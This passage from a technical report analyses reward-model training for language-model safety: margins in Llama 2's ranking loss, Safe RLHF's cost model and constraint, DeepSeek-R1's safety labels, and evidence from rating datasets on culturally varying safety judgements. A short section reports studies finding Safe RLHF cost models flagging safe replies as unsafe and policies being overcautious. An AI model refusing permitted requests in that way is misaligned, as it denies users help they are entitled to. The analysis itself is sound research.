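"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tested a small margin, from 1 for "significantly better" to 0 for the weakest preference, and a large one, from 3 to 0. When the preferred response in a "significantly better" pair already scores 1 point higher, the gradient is 0.269 without a margin and 0.881 with a margin of 3, so training with the large margin still strongly pushes the scores further apart even though the model ranks the pair correctly.

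The margin in the ranking loss depends on how far apart the rater placed the two responses, though some accounts describe it as a margin for severity. It may have little to do with how much harm the worse response could do. Two equally dangerous answers would get a small margin, as would two harmless ones.

The gains were slight. Meta reported the comparison only for its helpfulness reward model:

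| Accuracy on held-out pairs | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin also pushed the scores into two clusters at the extremes, and a large margin did this more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change in the reward distribution.

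With a margin, the gap also no longer directly reflects how the raters' votes split. Suppose every rater calls one of the wine answers "significantly better", with 60 per cent choosing the first and 40 per cent the second. With a margin of 3, the gap that minimises the average loss is about 2.3 instead of 0.405. Without a margin, a gap of 2.3 would correspond to 91 per cent agreement. On questions where communities hold strong and opposite views, a large margin would make a modest majority look like a consensus.

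Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It got finer distinctions instead by having annotators improve some of the preferred responses by hand. Each edited response ranked above the one originally chosen, and the rejected response ranked last.

Researchers have tried other margins. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used the difference between the two responses' numerical ratings, rescaled to at most 1, and no margin for datasets that contained only rankings. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set the margin from the reward model's own confidence, to save the cost of asking people, and reported better accuracy. But such a margin adds no new information about what raters think. According to Lambert, no use of preference strength has become standard practice.

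### Whether the score has to be a utility

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to read the score as a utility, a measure of how good or safe a response really is. Each response must have a fixed utility for its prompt, the same for everyone. Each rater must add a personal bias to the utility of each response and pick the one with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases must follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with the same spread for every pair. If the difference followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which has a slightly different curve in place of σ.

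Under these conditions, and some technical ones about the network and the data, Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the learned score gaps approach the true differences in utility. The estimates are least reliable when the two responses differ greatly in utility, because beyond a certain point almost everyone makes the same choice and the votes provide little information about the size of the difference. Obvious safe-unsafe pairs are therefore useful for teaching a reward model which response ranks higher, but not for measuring by how much.

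The conditions seem unlikely to hold for safety judgements. In the wine example, raters' biases would cluster by community rather than form a single bell curve around a shared value. In the festival example, where someone asks for help with a massacre, the biases would hardly vary. Since the formula fixes the spread of biases, a reward model can represent near-unanimity only by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. The gap therefore reflects both how far apart the responses are and how much raters disagree about them.

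Raheja and Pochhi also raise the problem of cycles. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different quality stands out in each comparison. A single score for each response cannot reproduce such a cycle. Even without a cycle, raters' preferences may not fit the model. If 60 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 69 per cent prefer A to C. When the real share is different, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

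Sun and colleagues reply that reward models may not need this precision. A reward model exists to find the better response, so any scores will do if they put responses in the right order. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. It requires a much weaker assumption about raters, that they are more likely to choose correctly when the true difference is larger. Bradley-Terry training is then one of several ways to get the order right.

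An alternative is to split each pair and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost, without seeing the other response. The classifier's output serves as the score. The labels still come from comparisons, so this differs from training on safety labels. In more than 12,000 runs with small open models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the classifiers usually selected better responses than Bradley-Terry models did. Bradley-Terry was ahead when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, which is a low error rate for human raters.

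The experiment suits the argument fairly well because the researchers judged each reward model by best-of-N selection with 500 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores matters too, because the ideal policy weights each response by the exponential of its score divided by β. Raheja and Pochhi stress this, as do Halpern and colleagues.

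A correct order is enough for choosing the single best response by one criterion, but most of the training that developers do also depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give any of three responses, only the top-ranked one is acceptable, and β is 0.5. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the ideal policy gives the second-ranked response 12 per cent of the time. If they are 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same, but the figure rises to 45 per cent. The sizes of the scores also matter when a developer combines two reward models. For Llama 2, Meta used the safety score on prompts that it had tagged as risky, and on any response whose safety score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, fell below 0.15. Everywhere else it used the helpfulness score. Stretching or squeezing the safety scores would preserve their order but could change which responses fell below the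 cut-off.

Sun and colleagues do without the logistic curve, but order consistency still assumes that a single true utility defines the right order, which is the most contestable assumption. In their simulations, one existing reward model supplied that utility, and label errors were random departures from it. Where communities order the responses differently, as with the wine request, changing the loss does not determine which order the reward model should learn.

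## Ranking two responses versus calling one safe

Even when everyone agrees which of two responses is safer, the safer one may not be fit to send. A ranking only puts the responses in order, whereas calling a response safe means that it meets a threshold. Developers need the ranking to train a policy to give better answers, and the threshold to decide whether to send an answer at all.

### A correct ranking of dangerous answers

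The two PKU-SafeRLHF answers that help a user steal secrets from a government database are both unsafe, but one is ranked less harmful. If a reward model scores the milder answer 3 and the worse one 0, the pairwise loss is only 0.049, and the pair counts as correct in a test of ranking accuracy. But best-of-N selection between the two would still give the user instructions for an attack.

Training a policy on these scores can have the same result. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two answers about half the time and refuses once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores the refusal 5. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the milder attack 95% of the time, the worse one about 5% and the refusal 0.14%. The reward model has ordered all three responses correctly, yet the trained policy helps with the attack more than 99% of the time. With β at 0.1, the policy would almost always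 refuse, but a developer can't tell from the scores that β needs to be lower, because three harmless answers could also score 5, 3 and 0.

The pairwise loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, so statisticians often set it by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to add up to zero. This makes the scores unique, but it puts zero at the average of the items being compared. In a set of ten dangerous answers, the less dangerous ones would get positive scores.

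*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer for safety gating, which means deciding whether to let a response through. The layer converts scores into probabilities. Developers need judgements about single responses to fit this layer, and rankings do not contain them.

### How the Safe RLHF cost model gets a zero

Dai and colleagues put such judgements into the loss itself. Their cost model *C* gives higher numbers to more harmful responses, so the "winner" of each pair is the more harmful response. If we call it *y<sub>h</sub>* and the less harmful one *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss on a pair is

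$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where *s* is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two are classification terms, which push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose the cost model gives the worse of the two database answers a cost of −1 and the milder one −4. The order is right, so the pairwise term is only 0.049, but both unsafe answers have negative costs, which classify them as safe, so the classification terms add 1.313 and 4.018. If the costs were 4 and 1, the gap and the pairwise term would be the same, but the classification terms would add only 0.018 and 0.313, and the total loss would fall from 5.38 to 0.38.

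Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons. They imagine a response *y<sub>0</sub>* on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe amounts to ranking it as more harmful than *y<sub>0</sub>*, which has probability σ(*C*(*y*) − 0), and labelling it safe amounts to the reverse ranking. Nobody has to write the boundary response, because only its cost enters the formula. Each prompt has its own boundary response, but all of them have a cost of zero, so a developer can compare costs across prompts, which the pairwise loss alone does not support.

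With only the classification terms, the cost would equal the log-odds that a rater calls the response unsafe. A cost of 0 would mean a 50% chance, and a cost of −3 about 5%. The pairwise term distorts these values somewhat because it also widens the gaps between responses with the same label.

### From the zero to a constraint

Dai and colleagues first state the aim as maximising helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they constrain the average instead:

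$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, *J<sub>R</sub>* is the average helpfulness reward and *d* adjusts the limit on the average cost. The average cost had to stay below 0 in the first round of training and below −3 in the second and third.

To solve this, the researchers use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the constraint that changes during training:

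$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. λ rises when a moving average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the first round, λ started at 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, so an average cost 2 points over the limit would raise λ by about 2% in one update.

Ignoring the penalty for straying from the starting model, each response in effect scores (*R* − λ*C*)/(1 + λ), where *R* is its helpfulness reward and *C* is its cost. Suppose a dangerous but useful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. At λ = 1, the dangerous answer scores 0.5 and the refusal 1.5. If λ falls to 0.1, they score about 2.5 and 0.3, so a positive cost doesn't stop the dangerous answer from scoring higher. The policy can then drift back towards dangerous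 answers until its average cost rises and λ increases again.

Averaging also lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 6 average −1.2, which satisfies a limit of zero. Lowering the limit to −3 reduces this offsetting but does not rule it out.

### Accuracy and the ablation

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on held-out data, along with a unified model trained on data from all three rounds:

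| Cost model | Pairs ordered correctly | Responses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Second round | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Third round | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Unified | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Classification got harder after the first round, probably because the researchers added prompts designed to defeat the policy and the policy produced fewer obviously dangerous answers.

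The model seems to have learned to tell safe responses from unsafe ones much better than to rank two responses with the same label. When one response is labeled safe and the other unsafe, the labels already determine their order. If 45% of the first-round test pairs were of this kind and the model ordered 95% of them correctly, it would have been right on only about 58% of the other pairs. The true share of safe-unsafe pairs may differ, but the estimate is consistent with how often the raters disagreed about rankings.

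Even these weak distinctions appear to help in training. In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, and kept the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies trained with these classifiers won fewer of GPT-4's comparisons with Alpaca-7B:

| Source of the cost | Win rate on harmlessness | Win rate on helpfulness |
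|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Highest of the 14 classifier probabilities | 64.5% | 74.0% |
| Average of the 14 classifier probabilities | 59.1% | 69.4% |

Ji and colleagues suggest that the average did worst because the number of categories a response falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. Fourteen category classifiers differ somewhat from one model trained on overall safety labels, but Dai and colleagues also found that using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using their own cost model.

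The researchers also considered the opposite change, removing the classification terms. Without them, there is no meaningful zero for adjusting λ, and the method reduces to subtracting cost from reward at a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. All of this evidence comes from a small 2023 model that gave dangerous answers about half the time. Degrees of harm are probably less useful for training a model that already refuses most dangerous requests.

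### Does the loss penalise safe responses?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that combining rankings with labels is a mistake. When two responses are both safe, the pairwise term still pushes up the cost of the less safe one. With enough comparisons, they say, this outweighs the safety label and gives a safe response a positive cost. They give two worked examples.

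In the first, a safe response has a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.609. The costs are on the correct sides of zero, but Pandit and colleagues report a pairwise loss of 11.736 and a full loss of 12.212, and conclude that training would push a good model in the wrong direction. However, they put the safe response in the first slot of the formula, which in Safe RLHF holds the more harmful one. The printed losses are also larger than the formula gives with either arrangement:

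| Calculation | Pairwise term | Full loss |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 11.736 | 12.212 |
| Safe response in the first slot | 3.55 | 3.96 |
| Harmful response in the first slot, as in Safe RLHF | 0.03 | 0.44 |

When the responses are in the right slots, the loss is small and training would push the two costs further apart, so the example doesn't support the objection.

The second example is more serious because the costs put the responses in the right order. One very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second response is also safe, but raters always judge it more harmful than the first. Pandit and colleagues count K(K − 1)/2 rankings for K responses, but only K safety labels. With five responses, there are ten rankings and five labels, and the second response's cost settles at about 0.1, just on the unsafe side.

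But the Safe RLHF loss includes both responses' safety labels every time it uses a pair. Five responses give ten ranking terms and twenty classification terms, so each response's label counts as often as the response appears in a ranking. With equal weights, the second response has a cost of −0.45, halfway between the first one's cost and zero, which is still safe. Its cost would turn positive only if the rankings had more than about 1.73 times the weight of its label.

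The version of the loss in the BeaverTails paper fits the objection better. Ji and colleagues average the classification term over single responses, which halves its weight, so a response's rankings outweigh its label by 2 to 1. This ratio does not grow with the number of responses, though. In the same example, with the first cost held at −0.9, the second response's cost would settle at about 0.12. If the first cost were below about −1.1, the second response would be on the safe side.

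Real training doesn't fix any cost in advance. Costs of −2 and −1 satisfy both the ranking and the two safe labels, and doubling them to −4 and −2 lowers every term in the loss, so the rankings and labels don't inherently conflict. A safe response could still get a positive cost if the network generalises badly, the labels contradict each other or training stops early, but those problems can affect any classifier.

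Pandit and colleagues' measurements are harder to dismiss. They generated 1,000 responses with a Safe RLHF policy and scored them with two cost models. One came from Safe RLHF, and the other was their own, trained on 2,500 responses with safety labels and no rankings. Their model classified 786 responses as safe, and experts agreed on 714 of them. The Safe RLHF model classified only 94 as safe, and experts agreed on 86. It therefore classified at least 628 safe responses as unsafe. One was a reply to a novelist that said a lock can't realistically be picked without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Another warned a user not to attempt social engineering, describing it as "dangerous and unethical." Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts to alarming words regardless of context.

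That may well be true, but the experiment does not show that the rankings caused the result. The two cost models also had different training data and started from different language models. The test prompts and the safety standard came from Pandit and colleagues' own project. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues report for the unified model, or with a policy whose training was supposed to keep this kind of cost low. A fair test would train two cost models on the same responses, one with the pairwise term and one without.

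Other researchers have complained that the policy itself is too cautious. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared Safe RLHF with four other methods on three open models. On Mistral-7B, GPT-4o gave the Safe RLHF policy 8.5 for harmlessness but only 3.4 for helpfulness, the lowest helpfulness score of the five. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, it came second on both. Too strict a limit on the average cost could also make a policy overcautious, even if the cost model's zero correctly separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

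### DeepSeek's single-response labels

To train R1, a reasoning model it has since replaced, the Chinese company DeepSeek used one reward model that learned helpfulness from pairs of responses and another that learned safety from single responses. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. For the safety model, they used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. The safety model judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, whereas the helpfulness model judged only the answer.

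Each general query belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and responses to it received only the corresponding reward. A bare refusal to a safety query could therefore receive as much reward as a careful answer with useful advice, unless the safety model happened to score them differently.

Although R1's safety model learned a threshold, the next stage of training largely discarded it. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question. To calculate each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to a dangerous question get safety scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 on a scale where 1 is safe, the last gets an advantage of about 1.7, ignoring any other rewards, so training makes it more likely.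 It would get the same advantage if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, even though a score of 1.0 means the answer is clearly safe. To keep the threshold, a developer has to use it outside this calculation, for example by rejecting every answer below a cut-off and sampling again.

Safety labels are easier to collect than rankings in one respect, because a rater needs only one response rather than a suitable pair. But a mild insult and a plan for a massacre both get the label "unsafe". A classifier may give the plan a higher score, but the score measures confidence that a response is unsafe, which can be just as high for the insult. Rankings can teach a model that the plan is worse, but not that the insult is also unacceptable.

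### One order, several thresholds

Communities can agree on an order and still disagree about what is safe. Suppose the parent who asked about wine for a 16-year-old gets one of three answers: one small glass, two large glasses, or as much as he likes. Most people would probably agree that each answer is more harmful than the one before. In a community where teenagers often taste wine at family meals, raters might accept the first answer and reject the other two. Raters in a community that forbids alcohol would reject all three. Their costs might look like this:

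| Answer | Community that allows a taste | Community that forbids alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| One small glass | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two large glasses | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| As much as he likes | 3 | 5 |

Every gap is the same in both columns, so the pairwise loss can't distinguish the two communities. A reward model trained on the first community's rankings would order these answers correctly for the second, but a classifier trained on the first community's safety labels would label a small glass as safe for the second.

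This does not mean that rankings generally carry across cultures better than labels. The original three answers to the wine question included a refusal, and the communities could disagree about how to rank those too. The BeaverTails raters agreed more on labels than on rankings, but they were applying a single written standard that defined what counted as safe.

If communities differ only in their threshold for calling a response safe, a developer could in principle keep the rankings and collect new safety labels from each community. Changing *d*, the constant that sets the limit in Safe RLHF, would not be enough, because it applies to the average over all prompts. A community that is stricter about alcohol may be more relaxed about gambling or political protest, so the threshold would have to change by a different amount for each subject.

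## Culturally contingent safety judgements: definition and evidence

Safety labels from two countries can differ for reasons that have little to do with values. Raters get tired, interpret vague instructions differently, and know different laws and phone numbers. Most of these problems are easy to fix, for example by rewriting the instructions. Disagreement between communities about what is harmful has no easy fix, so it is worth defining separately.

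### What counts as culturally contingent

A safety judgement is culturally contingent if it differs systematically between communities for the same prompt and response. "Systematically" means that new raters from the same communities would differ in the same way.

For two responses to one prompt, *a* and *b*, let *q<sub>g</sub>* be the share of community *g* who would rank *a* as safer than *b* if they read carefully, had the same instructions as everyone else and knew the same relevant facts. The ranking is culturally contingent between communities *g* and *h* if *q<sub>g</sub>* and *q<sub>h</sub>* differ, and it reverses if one is above a half and the other below. The definition also covers safety labels if *q* stands for the share who would call a single response unsafe.

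Differences between communities matter most for a reward model when their majorities prefer opposite responses. If 90% of one community and 60% of another prefer the same response, a single ranking matches both majorities, although the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores would be about 2.2 for the first community and 0.4 for the second. If the shares are 60% and 40%, any single ranking of the two responses contradicts one community's majority.

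In this report, a community is any group of people with shared norms. Researchers usually recruit by country, which is easy to record, but a community can be much smaller than a country or spread over several.

Five other things can make labels differ, and each has its own test:

| Why the labels differ | How to tell |
|---|---|
| Rater error | The same person gives another answer on a second, more careful reading |
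| Unclear instructions | The difference goes away when everyone knows exactly what to judge, and on whose behalf |
| Disagreement within one community | Every community splits in about the same proportion |
| Different laws | The difference goes away when raters know which law applies |
| Local facts | The difference goes away when raters know where the user lives and what is true there |

Error is common even among paid raters. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) had 19 people rate chatbot conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Random errors like these usually make differences between two communities harder to detect. But errors can also look like a cultural difference, for instance if raters in one country misread English slang more often than raters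 in another.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, collected ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images from 630 people. Each rater scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful an image was to them personally and how harmful other people would find it. On the personal question, Black raters' scores averaged 0.43 points higher than White raters'. On the question about other people, the gap was 0.20 points. If the instructions had just asked whether an image was harmful, some raters would have answered for themselves and some for other people, and the size of the gap would have depended on how many did each.

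### Cultural and legal safety in SafeWorld

*SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents 2,342 test questions about laws and local customs in 50 countries, and distinguishes cultural safety from legal safety. Cultural safety describes an environment that is "spiritually, socially, emotionally, and physically safe for people", which in practice means following a society's norms. One of its examples is taking off one's shoes before entering a home in many East Asian countries. Legal safety means obeying the rules that governments enact, such as the minimum age for drinking or marriage.

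An act can be legal but still offensive, such as giving a man a green hat in China, where the phrase "wearing a green hat" implies that his wife is unfaithful. Rules also vary within a country. In India, bans on cow slaughter are in state laws, and the national constitution only directs the states towards them. Yin and colleagues write that some states, such as West Bengal, allow the slaughter, but they are not quite right that national law prohibits it. Anyone can check this by looking up the law, as is typical for questions of legal safety.

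Many questions of cultural safety, as SafeWorld defines it, can also be answered by looking up facts. The benchmark is built from 7,447 norms and 6,652 policies that GPT-4-turbo proposed and local annotators checked, and Yin and colleagues chose topics on which local people broadly agree. For example, giving someone a green hat causes offence in China. A Brazilian rater who learns this will see that a chatbot shouldn't recommend one as a present for a Chinese colleague, and will then agree with a Chinese rater about which answer is better. Their first labels may have differed because the Brazilian didn't know this fact, but the judgement was not culturally contingent in the sense defined above.

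A judgement is contingent if the two raters still disagree about it after sharing everything they know. For example, they might agree that an answer breaks a local norm but disagree about whether breaking it does any harm.

### Wine, violence and a hotline number

In the example of the parent asking whether a 16-year-old may have some wine at a family dinner, part of the disagreement is about facts. A rater who prefers the refusal because she assumes the wine would be illegal may change her mind if she learns that it is legal where the family lives. Another may object less if she learns that the family's neighbours all do the same. A third believes that alcohol harms any minor, or that it is forbidden to everyone, and neither fact will change his mind. If his view is common in one community and rare in another, the ranking is culturally contingent. The example is invented, so it illustrates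 such a judgement but is not evidence that any exist.

The request for a plan to kill people at a street festival is a clear negative case. Raters may know different laws and have different religions, but *q* for the refusal should be close to 100% in every community because of what the user asks for. Other judgements about violence can still vary across cultures. For instance, communities may well disagree with the BeaverTails instructions about whether encouraging people to join a demonstration is unsafe.

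*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is easy to misclassify. In an experiment at OpenAI, annotators ranked responses to users who had written about self-harm. Some preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The paper gives this as an example of annotators falling back on personal biases when instructions are underspecified. It does not report how many annotators preferred those responses or where they lived.

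The hotline preference does not meet the definition, although it looks cultural because the annotators took one country for granted. People from any community would have no reason to prefer an American number if they knew the user was in Kenya. The annotators lacked a local fact, and the instructions did not tell them to consider where the user might be. Adding a sentence to the instructions would probably fix the problem for new labels, but relabelling the old data would cost money. If communities disagree about whether a reply should send a distressed person to a stranger on the telephone or to family, that could be a contingent judgement, but this case offers no evidence on whether they do.

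### DICES: raters in the United States and India

The most direct comparison of two countries on chatbot safety comes from Google's DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked raters about its last reply. One part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States. The other, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 104 US raters who remained after the researchers removed careless ones. Raters answered 16 or 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar matters, and a single "unsafe" answer made the reply unsafe.

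Only DICES-990 can say anything about countries. Aroyo and colleagues compared raters in pairs by writing each person's answers about a conversation as a string of 72 zeros and ones, three for each of the 24 questions, and measuring how far two strings differed. Zero means that two raters gave identical answers. The average distances within each country, for raters recruited through two different platforms, were:

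| Pairs of raters | First platform | Second platform | Both platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the United States | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| Both in India | 0.045 | 0.082 | 0.064 |

If the distance is the share of entries that differ, as it usually is, two US raters disagreed on about one question in 24, and two Indian raters on slightly more than two in 24. US raters agreed with each other significantly more than with Indian raters, so the countries differ. But two raters drawn from the whole group were 0.047 apart on average, which implies a distance of roughly 0.045 between a US rater and an Indian one. Indian raters therefore differed more from each other, on average, than from US raters.

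The platform may matter too. Indian raters from the first platform were about as consistent with each other as US raters from the second. The overall difference between platforms was not statistically significant, but the comparison is a reminder that the 50 or so contractors in India do not represent the whole country.

DICES-350 includes an example of disagreement within one country. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Among US raters, 36% of White raters (9 of 25) and 70% of Black raters (16 of 23) called the reply unsafe. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence against Black Americans explain the gap. Their totals imply that about 64% of the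 remaining raters also called the reply unsafe, so the White raters were the unusual group.

This fits the definition of a reversal, and the two communities share a country and its laws. But the evidence is thin. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations, a few would show a gap this large by chance.

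Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, and found no clear effect of race or ethnicity alone when they held other characteristics constant. Race or ethnicity mattered more in combination with other characteristics, such as gender. East Asian women, for example, were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. The statistical model did not include country, and many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so their results could reflect ethnicity, country or both.

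### D3CODE: offensiveness and moral values in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), another Google dataset, covers far more countries. The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social-media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then filled in a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. People, not a chatbot, wrote the 4,554 comments, and the researchers chose half of them because earlier raters had probably disagreed about them.

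Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed the same data earlier in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They found that differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, about eleven times as much as differences between countries (2.9%) and regions (0.7%) combined.

The regional differences were small, but 25 of the 28 possible pairs of regions differed significantly. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and countries it has influenced culturally, such as Japan and Vietnam) to 1.13 in Latin America and 1.19 in the Arab countries. The largest gap, 0.39 points, was less than a third of the typical spread of ratings within one region. The differences remained after accounting for age, gender and social status. China had unusually low ratings, possibly because of the age of its raters, but the regional results held when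 China was excluded.

The researchers gave half of the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" to test whether vague instructions explained the regional differences. The F statistic, which compares differences between groups with the spread inside them, was 18.95 for people without the definition and 15.22 for people with it. A shared definition therefore reduced the regional differences only modestly.

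Davani and colleagues found that regional differences in concern for care and purity partly accounted for the remaining regional differences in ratings. A person's own values predicted their ratings better than their country's average values did. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the country's average had no statistically significant effect.

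The 2.9% measures how much countries differ in overall strictness. If everyone in one country rates every comment half a point higher, the share of variance attributed to country rises, even though raters there put the comments in the same order as everyone else. Two countries can take offence at entirely different comments without adding to that share, provided that their average ratings match. Differences in which comments people find offensive are the ones that matter for a reward model trained on rankings, and the published breakdown does not isolate them.

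Individual comments that divide regions are weak evidence of cultural differences in themselves, but they are good candidates for a larger study. For example, one comment complained that transgender athletes were the result of feminism. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. But a region may have had only three raters for a given comment. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, the eight regional majorities would split four against four 27% of the time by chance.

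The use of English may have led the study to understate or overstate cultural differences. All the participants said they read and wrote English well, and fluent English speakers in Egypt or Vietnam may resemble Americans more than their neighbours do, which would hide some differences. But Davani and colleagues also report that people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, against 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Readers in Canada and Britain are unlikely to have understood less. People elsewhere may have been less willing to admit confusion and guessed instead, and the resulting errors could be mistaken for cultural differences.

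### PluriHarms: 100 people in one country

*PluriHarms* (2026) is useful for seeing how much people within one country can differ, but it doesn't compare countries, because all of its raters were based in the United States. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write milder and more harmful versions of existing prompts, 62,612 in all, and used an algorithm to select 150, most of them borderline. One hundred people each rated all 150 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw the users' requests but no responses.

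Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. In a separate analysis, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race and the importance of religion had no clear effect on their own.

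Another experiment suggests that the disagreement was not mostly noise. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 points when it received the group's average ratings instead. People's judgements therefore followed personal patterns stable enough to predict, even though broad labels such as race or income captured little of them.

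A rater's nationality is therefore a poor guide to what that rater thinks is harmful. Recruiting raters in ten countries would give a developer some differences of opinion not found within a single country, but ten raters from one country already disagree a good deal.

### Why one score cannot be right for everyone

The case against a single reward model for all communities is a short argument:

1. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss gives one score to each prompt and response.
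2. For some prompts, the right order of two responses depends on the community.
3. The community is not part of the reward model's input.
4. Therefore, for those prompts, no set of scores gives the right order for every community.

If response *a* to prompt *x* is safer than *b* by one community's standards and less safe by another's, a reward model *r* agrees with the first community only if *r(x, a)* > *r(x, b)*, and with the second only if *r(x, a)* < *r(x, b)*. Both cannot be true, and more data, a larger network or a different loss would not change that. When the training data contains votes from both communities, training produces a compromise between them, which may be wrong for one community or unsatisfactory for both.

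Step 1 is hard to dispute because it describes how the model works. A developer can add the community to the input, but then step 3 no longer holds.

One objection to step 2 is that people everywhere judge some harms alike, the festival request being the obvious example. The rating studies give this objection some support. Rastogi and colleagues found that their diverse group of raters disagreed with trained experts much more about images involving bias than about violent or sexual ones. In PluriHarms, too, people disagreed less about mild requests than about those of moderate or fairly high harm. If the worst harms are also the least controversial, a single reward model may be adequate where mistakes would do the most damage.

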